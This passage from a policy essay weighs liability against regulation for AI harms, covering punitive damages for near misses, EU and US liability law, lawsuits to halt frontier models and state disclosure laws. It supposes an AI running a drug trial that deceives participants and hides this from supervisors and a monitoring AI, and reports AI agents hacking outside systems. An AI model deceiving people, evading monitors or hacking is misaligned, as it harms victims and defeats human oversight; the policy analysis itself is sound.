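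A single multiplier also makes developers pay too much for some harms and too little for others when some are easier to trace. Suppose a developer pays for 55% of the harm its chatbot does to users, who have stored conversations as evidence, but only 5% of the harm from AI-assisted fraud. If the two do equal harm, the average is 30%. Multiplying every award by 3.3 would make the developer pay for 183% of the harm to users and 17% of the harm from fraud. Courts would need a separate multiplier for each kind of harm, and nobody has the figures to calculate them. Larger awards would also attract more claims. If the number of claims doubled and courts kept the old multiplier, the developer would pay for twice the harm it caused.

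### Weil's damages for near misses

No damages multiplier can make a developer pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it. Weil proposes making the developer pay for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. The developer would be strictly liable for the accident and would also owe punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. Unable to recruit enough people honestly, it deceives and coerces others into joining, and conceals this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of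 the $100,000. A developer with $65 billion could afford the total of $2.01 billion, but could not pay for the catastrophe.

These figures give the developer the right incentive only if almost every deployment of this kind ends in a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. The punitive award would then have to be $20 billion, or $200 billion if only one in a hundred did.

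Weil acknowledges this dependence on early warnings. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest loss that insurers would accept. With only ten, they would probably not make developers guard against the most extreme risks. A system might also behave well until it had a chance to do great damage, leaving no near miss to punish. If near misses are rare, Weil would consider requiring official approval for AI models, as the US does for drugs.

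Juries would also have to estimate the size of the risk. In the clinical trial, an estimate of 0.02% would give each participant $2 million, while 2% would give each of them $200 million. Weil replies that every safety policy relies on such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. But a regulator can often use a rougher estimate. To require the $40 million precaution, it needs to know only that doing so prevents more than $40 million of expected harm. If the true figure is $100 million, an estimate of $50 million or $500 million leads to the same rule.

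American law would need to change too. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that few AI victims could prove either. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, but they could not remove the constitutional limit on the size of punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected punitive damages 145 times as large as the compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be acceptable. Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. If it were limited to nine times, the 100 participants would receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of the $2 billion risk.

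Some precedents favour Weil. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the wrongdoer's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the case, and a catastrophe would mainly harm such people.

The Hugging Face break-in resembles the near misses Weil has in mind, but it might not have led to punitive damages even under these rules. Courts generally award punitive damages only when a claim for some other loss succeeds. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities traditionally covers physical harm, so a legislature would have to extend it to computer intrusions. A very large potential award might then overcome Hugging Face's reluctance to sue.

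Weil wants legislatures to set these rules in advance, because a developer changes its behaviour only if it expects to pay. Weil also accepts that liability cannot address some risks. For example, Meta might publish a model that helps Chinese companies catch up, and OpenAI might respond by rushing out a dangerous product. Nobody could plausibly sue Meta for the resulting harm, so Weil thinks direct regulation of open models may be necessary.

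### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Larger awards do not help a victim who cannot prove her case. Ramakrishnan's behavioral malfunction doctrine would require less proof from her. It resembles a rule in product liability. If the brakes on a new car fail during normal driving, the driver does not have to identify the broken part, as long as such failures usually result from a defect and she can rule out other causes.

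Ramakrishnan would likewise let a jury infer a developer's carelessness from a model's clearly flawed behaviour. The developer could reply with evidence of its precautions.

This could make smaller cases worth bringing. In the earlier example, a fraud victim lost $200,000, and her lawyer expected to earn about $27,000 from a case that required $100,000 of expert work. If the doctrine cut the cost of expert work to $20,000, the lawyer could take the case, assuming the court also recognised the victim's purely financial loss.

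An AI malfunction is weaker evidence of carelessness than failed brakes or a falling barrel. A barrel rarely falls out of a warehouse window unless someone has been careless, but a frontier model may malfunction even after its developer has taken every known precaution. Ramakrishnan can answer that releasing such an unpredictable model may itself be careless. A model can also cause harm without malfunctioning, as when it finds a flaw in a program for a hacker who asked it to.

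### The European directives

The European Union has already adopted several repairs of this kind. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, became law in 2024 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A claimant still has to prove that a defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive also makes evidence easier to obtain. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. The malfunction presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's doctrine, but the court presumes a defect in the product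 rather than carelessness by the developer.

If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving her case after disclosure because the technology is so complex, she has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

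A European family in the Raines' position could therefore seek OpenAI's test records early in the case and argue that a chatbot that encouraged suicide had obviously malfunctioned. The company could not use its terms of service to limit its liability. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological injury, which American negligence law often does not.

The directive has large gaps, however. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot recover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business. The directive would not help Hugging Face, or someone whose savings an AI agent had stolen. A company also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific knowledge available, unless the member state has removed that defence. A developer whose model failed in a wholly new way would probably use this defence.

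The presumption based on broken safety rules applies only if a public authority has written relevant rules, so Europe's reform relies partly on regulation, including the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The reform is also too new to show how much more developers will pay.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, such as a claim against an employer whose hiring software discriminated against an applicant. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant had proved that a company breached a duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output.

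The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Industry groups had argued that the revised product directive and the AI Act made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on it, blamed industry lobbying for the decision. The withdrawal left fault-based claims to each country's law. It also weakens the assumption that liability reform is politically easier than regulation, because the Union passed the AI Act but could not agree on the liability proposal.

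### American liability bills

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the claim would cover defective designs, missing warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects present at deployment. The bill would settle whether an AI system is a product, a question *Garcia* left to other courts. Part of the bill comes from a model law by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts legislation for the states.

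Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since proposed a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that supporters argue liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks. To cover the Hugging Face break-in, the law would have to apply even when nobody at the company intended its agents to hack anyone, because proving intent is the main obstacle under the existing hacking statute.

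Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released on October 7, 2026, would clarify when developers are liable for harm done by their agents, according to Wu. It focuses on third parties, who have no contract with the developer. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day.

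Other proposals combine liability with regulation. The draft Trump America AI Act would subject both developers and the businesses that deploy their systems to liability and a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). After winning both chambers of Congress in November, Democrats were preparing bills on company liability and independent testing of advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

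Modest reforms could be enough to make the developer in the worked example buy the precaution. As before, suppose victims trace 80% of the harm, make claims over 75% of that and recover half of what they claim. If a new law raised the claiming rate to 90% and recoveries to 60%, the developer would pay for 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 43% of the harm, which would make the precaution worth buying. But these bills cannot help victims who never discover that an AI system was involved. If victims traced only 40% of the harm, the developer would only break even on the precaution even if all of those victims sued and recovered in full.

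### Asking a court to stop frontier development

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could in principle prevent harm without any new law. On November 12, 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). An injunction would not depend on the companies' ability to pay for a catastrophe or require anyone to calculate damages.

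The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop business practices that break other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

- building AI systems that improve themselves;
- developing AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
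- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

No statute expressly forbids companies from building AI that matches human intelligence. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal wrong that covers conduct endangering a community's health or interfering with its use of property. They point to past intrusions by AI agents and to warnings from the companies' executives, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly."

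The cost-benefit reasoning in the worked example would justify enormous precautions against a 25% chance of disaster. But American courts have traditionally refused to stop a nuisance that has not yet happened unless the harm is very likely, and a 25% chance may not be enough. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers were wary of such suits even before the nonprofits filed theirs.

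Because the intrusions have already happened, they give the nonprofits a better basis for a narrower order than for a ban on all new frontier models. A judge could require developers to keep dangerous tests off the internet without first deciding how likely human extinction is. A ban would require much more evidence about future harm.

Florida's request is somewhat narrower than the nonprofits'. In September 2026, the state asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The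 lawsuit may have contributed to that decision, but news of further intrusions by OpenAI's agents had also broken that month.

OpenAI told Florida that it would support policies "that apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". The point is fair, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in making it, because an injunction binds only the defendants. The judge would also have to decide which models count as advanced and which safeguards are good enough, probably with help from experts hired by each side.

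General law may also discourage developers from agreeing to slow down. Bot Mutiny notes a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A company could therefore face one claim for continuing its research and another for agreeing with competitors to slow down.

### Ball's objections to wider liability

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, thinks repairing liability in these ways could do more harm than good. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that software became the main source of American growth partly because its makers were so hard to sue. Other successful technologies also had protection from liability, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches and social media.

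Two of these examples support Ball's argument less than they seem to, because safety rules applied before anyone was hurt. The US government had to authorise COVID vaccines before doctors could give them to the public, and it licenses commercial rocket launches and requires the operators to carry insurance. Social media fits the argument better, but the lawsuits over children's mental health suggest that protecting it from liability also had drawbacks.

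Ball also objects that tort law compensates victims erratically, with a few winning large sums and most receiving little. It is also expensive. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell estimated that delivering a dollar to a victim through product liability costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. Judges have tended to widen liability over time, so Ball doubts that a limited new rule would stay limited.

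For ordinary commercial uses of AI agents, Ball would rely mainly on contracts. AI systems acting for the developer and its customer would negotiate who pays if something goes wrong, and in return the developer would be protected from tort claims. The developer might offer generous cover to a florist and much less to a hospital. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and the contracts could include compensation for people outside the agreement.

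In a reply published with Ball's essay, a reader points out that outsiders have no say in these contracts. A bystander injured by a careless developer never agreed to bear the loss, and could do much less than the developer to prevent it. The contracting parties would also have little reason to pay her generously unless the law already gave her a claim. The reader accepts that litigation is expensive, but notes that the expense also deters injured people from suing, and would rather make lawsuits cheaper than abolish them.

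Weil expects regulation to hold back innovation at least as much as strict liability would for the same reduction in risk. Strict liability should stop a developer only when the expected harm outweighs the benefits, whereas a regulator may set some rules too strictly and others too loosely. This argument assumes that courts measure harm accurately, which is most doubtful for the near-miss damages that Weil's proposal needs.

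Ball does not defend the present law either. Judges could extend liability to AI at any time, so Ball considers doing nothing the riskiest choice for developers. One compromise would be to accept a central regulator in exchange for protection from lawsuits, or at least firm limits on them. Another would be a safe harbour, which would protect developers from liability if they follow the industry's best practices. A start-up with a better idea could ignore those practices and rely on its insurance.

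On catastrophic risks, Ball is closer to the supporters of regulation. Ball thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak reason to prevent extreme disasters, because managers tend to avoid thinking about them. Ball suggests addressing these risks with technical standards or a collective insurance scheme like the one for nuclear power.

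## The argument for rules that apply before harm

If liability reform will not be enough, a legislature can require precautions directly. The second-best argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Developers pay for too little of the harm they cause.
2. Repairs to liability law will not close the gap.
3. Some safety rule would reduce harm by more than it costs.
4. A public authority can find that rule.

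Someone who accepts only the first two has a complaint about liability, but no reason to expect better from regulation.

Underpayment matters only when it changes a decision, as it does in the worked example when the developer's share falls below 40%. Court payments are also only part of what deters a company. Ramakrishnan cites studies finding that lawsuits deter companies more by damaging their reputations than by costing them money. The first premise is therefore uncertain for chatbot injuries, where families have records and newspapers report the deaths, but it is much stronger for a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer owns.

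The second premise also depends on the kind of harm. Modest reforms might lead the developer in the worked example to buy its precaution, but they would not help victims who never learn that an AI system was involved. Hilbert is more optimistic, and thinks existing law is enough for most cases. Hilbert would fill the remaining gaps, such as harm that appears only after deployment, with reforms modelled on environmental, vaccine and financial regulation. These models already combine liability with rules. American vaccines, for example, need official approval, and a tax on them pays for a compensation fund.

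### Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem

The second-best argument takes its name from a theorem that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. An ideal economy satisfies many conditions, such as every price matching the cost of producing one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one condition cannot hold, satisfying all the others is generally not the best policy, and satisfying one more of them can make people worse off.

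Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, gives an example with three goods that matter equally to consumers. The first is untaxed, and the government cannot remove a 100% tax on the second. Removing a tax on the third lowers welfare if that tax was below 61%, because consumers then buy more of the third good and less of the second, which they already buy too little of due to its tax. The best tax on the third good is about 26%.

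Scholars often apply the theorem to institutions and policies, although it originally concerned markets, as *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* explains. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $50 million, bring outsiders $60 million in benefits and cause $100 million of expected harm. The release would leave society $10 million better off. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would hold the model back, while one that paid for 30% would release it. Full liability would therefore make society worse off in this case, unless someone also paid the developer for the benefits to outsiders.

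The theorem does not favour regulation either. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had argued that policymakers who know little should apply the ideal rule wherever they can. Lipsey replied that Ng's own assumptions support leaving things as they are, and that more realistic assumptions give no general reason to prefer any policy, including the status quo. Supporters of AI rules who point to flaws in liability, and opponents who argue that rules distort markets, therefore both need evidence about the particular rule.

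Lipsey thinks economists can still answer narrower questions, such as where to build a bridge to relieve traffic. A legislature could similarly ask which precautions would reduce hacking by AI agents at the lowest cost.

### What a required precaution has to achieve

In the worked example, suppose a public authority spends $10 million a year writing and enforcing a rule that requires the $40 million precaution. The rule then costs society $50 million a year. If the precaution works, it prevents $100 million of expected harm, so the rule is worth having only if the precaution has more than a 50% chance of working. At 80%, society gains $30 million a year on average, and at 30% it loses $20 million.

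This calculation assumes that the developer would otherwise skip the precaution. If there were a one-in-four chance that it would buy the precaution anyway, the break-even chance would rise to about 53%, because the authority's $10 million would sometimes achieve nothing.

### Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, how likely the injurer is to escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

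Companies usually know more about their own activities than an authority does, and frontier developers know more about their models, which favours liability. But an authority could learn things that no single developer knows, such as what failures other developers have had or what intelligence agencies have discovered about foreign hackers. In an extension of his formal model, Shavell shows that regulation can correct companies' mistakes when the authority understands part of the risk better than they do.

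Competition can make such mistakes worse. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a "winner's curse", in which the companies that release models most eagerly are those that most underestimate the danger. Suppose each of five developers could earn $80 million from a release that would do $100 million of expected harm, but their estimates of that harm range from $60 million to $140 million. The developer with the lowest estimate goes ahead, even if it expects to pay for all the harm. A rule that applied to all five would not depend on each company's own estimate.

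A developer cannot pay more in damages than it has, which favours regulation for the largest disasters. This limit matters much less for chatbot injuries, at least for the richest companies.

Developers are much more likely to escape suit for AI-assisted fraud than for harm to chatbot users. On this factor, regulation therefore has a clear advantage in cases of fraud, provided the authority can find a precaution that reduces such fraud.

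Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation. Courts spend money mainly when someone sues, while a regulator has to pay its staff every year, even to inspect companies that would have been careful anyway. The small number of frontier developers limits this cost, but qualified inspectors are scarce.

A rule can also save legal costs by preventing accidents. In the worked example, the precaution cuts the damages of a developer at 30% by $30 million a year. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that product liability cases generate about a dollar of legal and administrative expenses for each dollar of damages, so the precaution would save another $30 million a year in those expenses. The expense per dollar would probably be lower for a $10 billion accident, but even a third of that saving would cover the authority's budget.

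Shavell's 1983 working paper of the same name concludes that liability should be the main control on the ordinary accidents typical of tort law, while activities that pose serious health or environmental hazards need direct regulation. A single AI model can create both kinds of risk. The four factors make liability more suitable for its conversations with individual users, and regulation more suitable for any catastrophe it might cause.

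### Using liability and regulation together

A legislature can also combine the two. In Shavell's formal model, companies know how much harm they could do, but the regulator knows only how that harm varies across companies, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Liability lets each company choose its own level of care, but the company chooses too little because it may escape suit or be unable to pay. The company minimizes the same cost as in the judgment-proof model, with the expected payment multiplied by *q*, the chance that victims sue:

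*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *A*).

An example with two developers shows how these errors compare. If the low-risk developer spends $*x* million a year on care, its remaining expected harm is $400 million divided by *x*. For the high-risk developer, it is $10 billion divided by *x*. The sum of spending on care and expected harm is lowest when the first spends $20 million and the second $100 million. If there were no liability and the regulator could not tell the two apart, the best single standard would be about $72 million, which is far too high for the low-risk developer and too low for the high-risk one.

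The table shows the combined yearly cost of care and harm, which would be $240 million if both developers spent the ideal amounts on care. The figures are for strict liability and exclude administrative costs.

| Share of harm paid | Liability alone | Regulation alone | Both | Best required spending with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | $246 million | $288 million | $245 million | $20 million |
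| 30% | $285 million | $288 million | $277 million | $20 million |
| 10% | $417 million | $288 million | $288 million | $72 million |

If a developer that causes harm has a 64% chance of being held liable, liability alone makes the high-risk developer spend $80 million on safety. The regulator can therefore set the minimum at $20 million, which suits the low-risk developer. If the chance is 10%, the high-risk developer would voluntarily spend only $32 million. The regulator then does better to require $72 million from both developers, and liability adds nothing to what either spends.

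Shavell proves that the need for regulation depends on how well liability works. When liability works perfectly, no regulation is needed. When it works moderately well, using both is best, and the regulatory standard can be lower than it would be without liability. When liability is very weak, regulation alone does just as well as both together.

Administrative costs can change whether adding a rule is worthwhile. At 30%, adding the rule to liability saves less than $8 million a year, which would not pay for a $10 million authority. At 10%, it saves $129 million. The original worked example gives a different answer at 30% because its developer must either buy the whole precaution or skip it. The case for a rule therefore depends on both how much harm developers pay for and how much care liability already produces.

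Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also support using both liability and regulation, but for a different reason. They study negligence law when companies do not know how much care courts will demand. Taking more care reduces the harm a company may have to pay for and makes a court less likely to find it negligent.

If the legal standard is very unclear, extra care may hardly affect the verdict. Suppose the developer in the worked example expects courts to find it negligent after 30% of accidents without the $40 million precaution and after 25% with it. The precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $35 million, so the developer skips it.

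A developer may also spend too much on precautions. Suppose it has already taken the first precaution, and a second would also cost $40 million but prevent only another $10 million of harm. If the second precaution cut the chance of a negligence finding from 50% to 10%, it would save the developer an expected $41 million. The developer would buy it, even though it costs society more than the harm it prevents.

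A minimum safety standard raises spending in both situations, so it helps in the first and hurts in the second. Kolstad and colleagues' 1987 working paper gives genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great legal uncertainty, and car accidents as an example of little uncertainty. Frontier AI is closer to genetic engineering because courts have barely begun to define reasonable care for it.

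Kolstad and colleagues also find that the minimum should usually be below the ideal level of care. A company that meets the minimum knows a court may still demand more, so it adds a margin of safety. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, completed the argument by adding a mild assumption. The 1987 paper suggests that regulation may have to work without liability when a harm is new, may be catastrophic, and leaves victims little chance of winning a suit. A legislature could therefore set modest requirements for risks that liability already controls fairly well, but it should not count on developers to exceed a modest minimum for catastrophic risks.

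### How liability discourages research into risks

The second-best argument is based on liability being too weak. Ramakrishnan separately warns that liability can also do harm, because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

Suppose a developer could study whether its model has a flaw that the $40 million precaution would fix. Without the study, it expects to pay for 30% of $200 million in annual harm, or $60 million a year. If victims could use the study in court, it would expect to pay for 60% of any harm. It would then buy the precaution, but it would also expect to pay $60 million in damages for the remaining $100 million in harm, bringing its total cost to $100 million. The developer is therefore better off without the study, even though the study would leave society $60 million a year better off, before counting the cost of the study itself.

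A developer that always paid for all the harm would run the study, because doing so would let it reduce its total cost from $200 million to $140 million. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, suggested strict liability for certain risks as a possible remedy, along with requiring companies to investigate or treating their investigations as evidence of reasonable care. By 2026 Ramakrishnan doubted that strict liability would help much, partly because evidence of wrongdoing would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering.

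The problem exists elsewhere, but Ramakrishnan thinks it is especially serious in AI because the companies have so much of the expertise. Outsiders depend on them to discover whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

Legislatures could try to counteract these incentives within liability law. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for and disclose the harm they cause, or that fail to hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, executives and directors could be personally liable if the company had no independent investigators, or had skipped a precaution that a comparable competitor used. Their personal wealth would cover almost none of the losses, but the prospect of losing it could still influence their decisions. Ramakrishnan thinks these proposals deserve study but doubts they would be enough.

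Liability also gives developers some reason to test. OpenAI is using its safety tests to defend itself in *Raine*, and a company with no such record could look careless. Nobody has measured which incentive is stronger for AI developers.

### Lessons from cybersecurity

The best evidence for rules that apply before harm comes from cybersecurity, which Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* to argue against relying mainly on liability and insurance for AI. Companies that suffer data breaches have faced lawsuits for years, and many carry insurance, but they have often put more effort into limiting their liability than into improving their security.

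In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods described how this happens, based on interviews with lawyers, investigators and insurers. After a breach, a company's lawyers often take charge of the investigation so that its findings stay confidential. They may tell investigators not to write a report, or restrict who can read it, so the company's security staff may never receive the recommendations. The lawyers' concern about disclosure is realistic, since in 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give claimants an outside firm's report on a breach that had affected about 100 million Americans.

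Insurers could in principle demand better security, but they have had trouble finding out which safeguards work, and have often relied on questionnaires that customers fill in themselves. With AI, many insurers are avoiding the risk altogether, which the think tank CSIS calls "regulating by withdrawal". Its paper *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

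AI insurance may do better than this history suggests. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI responding to Schwarcz and Wolff, an employee of an AI insurance start-up points to several new companies competing to price AI risks. Cyber insurers also improved with experience. After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, many began to require stronger login protection. But that experience came from thousands of attacks, and insurers cannot wait for even a few AI catastrophes before learning how to insure against them.

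The comparison also has limits as evidence about liability. A breached company is the victim of a crime, and most people whose data it exposes have small losses that are hard to prove. A developer facing claims over several deaths has more reason to fix its product than a breached company has to fix its security. The two cases are most alike in how companies handle evidence, because an AI developer's lawyers can restrict an internal investigation in the same way.

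### Whether an authority can know enough

Weil disagrees with van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung mainly about the fourth premise of the second-best argument, that an authority can find a good rule. In May 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that they would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. They would use tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives, and then to encourage precautions beyond the legal minimum. They also thought courts could adapt to new technology more easily than regulators.

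Weil replied that August that liability should be central, because a regulator has to estimate the same risks as a jury, but earlier and with less information. Weil accepts that some rules would clearly be worth their cost, but thinks developers who expect to be liable would take the required precautions anyway. Rules also tend to require established practices, whereas strict liability gives developers a reason to find better ones.

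The claim that developers would take the obvious precautions anyway rests on the assumption that legislatures have already adopted Weil's reforms. Under present law, the developer in the worked example may skip its precaution. Waiting for better information also has a drawback, because a jury gets it only after someone has been hurt, and in a catastrophe that would be too late.

Weil's strongest point is that nobody knows how to make extremely capable AI systems safe. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but Weil thinks no set of rules short of a worldwide ban on models above a certain capability could do the same for AI. This is a good reason to doubt that a rule could guarantee complete safety, but a weaker objection to a rule that would only halve the chance of an accident. Liability cannot make developers use safety methods that nobody has invented either.

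Weil also proposes requiring developers to carry insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough money to cover itself could not release the model. Weil describes this as partly regulation. The insurer would have to judge the risk before release, and would lack much the same information as a regulator.

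Weil acknowledges other limits of liability. It works poorly across borders unless countries agree to enforce each other's judgments. Developers may also be unable to keep out government hackers, no matter how much they expect to pay in damages, so Weil would accept some security rules along with direct government help.

Even perfect liability would leave too little safety research, because the results are a public good that others can use without paying. A supporter of liability makes this point in another post for the Institute for Law & AI. Suppose a $50 million research project would save each of five developers $20 million in expected damages. Together they would save $100 million, but none would save enough to justify paying for it alone. A subsidy would address this problem more directly than a safety rule.

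Ramakrishnan has come to favour regulation more since that exchange, as dangerous capabilities have emerged. Ramakrishnan cites an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Ramakrishnan also wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2024 that detailed safety rules might be premature because people understood little about AI safety. People still understand little about it, but Ramakrishnan now treats that as a reason to make developers investigate.

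The law Ramakrishnan wants would require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and would give government officials or independent private experts the power to check that they do. This is easier for an authority than choosing every precaution itself, and it could improve the authority's later decisions.

Suppose the $40 million precaution in the worked example has only a 40% chance of working. Requiring it immediately would leave society $10 million a year worse off on average. Now suppose the authority first requires a $5 million test and orders the precaution only if the test shows that it works. If the test is always right, society gains an average of $9 million in the first year, after paying for the test and the authority. If the test gives the wrong answer one time in five, the gain disappears.

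## Duties to disclose, test and take care

American states have so far passed milder laws than the one Ramakrishnan wants. A large developer has to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but it decides which precautions to promise. Bills in Congress would add a duty of care, outside inspectors or government standards.

### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

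California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their risk assessments in that report and publish a framework explaining how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect their model weights.

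SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

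Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. Only the California Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a similar structure and uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

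Illinois's SB 315, which became law in 2026, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports for catastrophic risks. It differs from the California and New York laws mainly in requiring outside evaluation. Both states considered that requirement but dropped it, and only ask developers to disclose whether they use outside evaluators, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Published frameworks could help a claimant prove carelessness. If a developer promised a test and then skipped it, the claimant can cite the company's own account of what it considered necessary. If its competitors all say they run the test, she can argue that the developer fell below industry practice. Courts could gradually use such documents to develop a standard of care for frontier AI, which now lacks one.

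But a company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to make vague ones. Victims may also struggle to obtain incident reports. California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, so a fraud victim would still not learn which model the criminal had used.

The thresholds exclude most of the harm at issue in current lawsuits. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to kill himself does not create a catastrophic risk under these laws. Even the Hugging Face break-in might not have required a report in California, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in could still qualify on other grounds, for example if a model deceived its developer in a way that revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

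California's penalties are also small compared with the cost of many precautions. In the worked example, a developer that pays for 30% of the harm gains $10 million a year by skipping the $40 million precaution. If it had promised the precaution in its framework, a single $1 million penalty would still leave it $9 million better off. Without such a promise, it might not be breaking the law by skipping the precaution.

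Complying with these laws should be fairly cheap, since many large developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. CSIS finds that the state bills closest to existing industry practice became law, while more demanding ones failed. Staying close to existing practice also limits how much the laws can change what developers do.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. A coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen thinks disclosure is too weak. In a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

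Some senators have proposed a narrower measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The agency could then compare developers wherever they were based, but a victim would still have to prove her own case.

### A statutory duty of care

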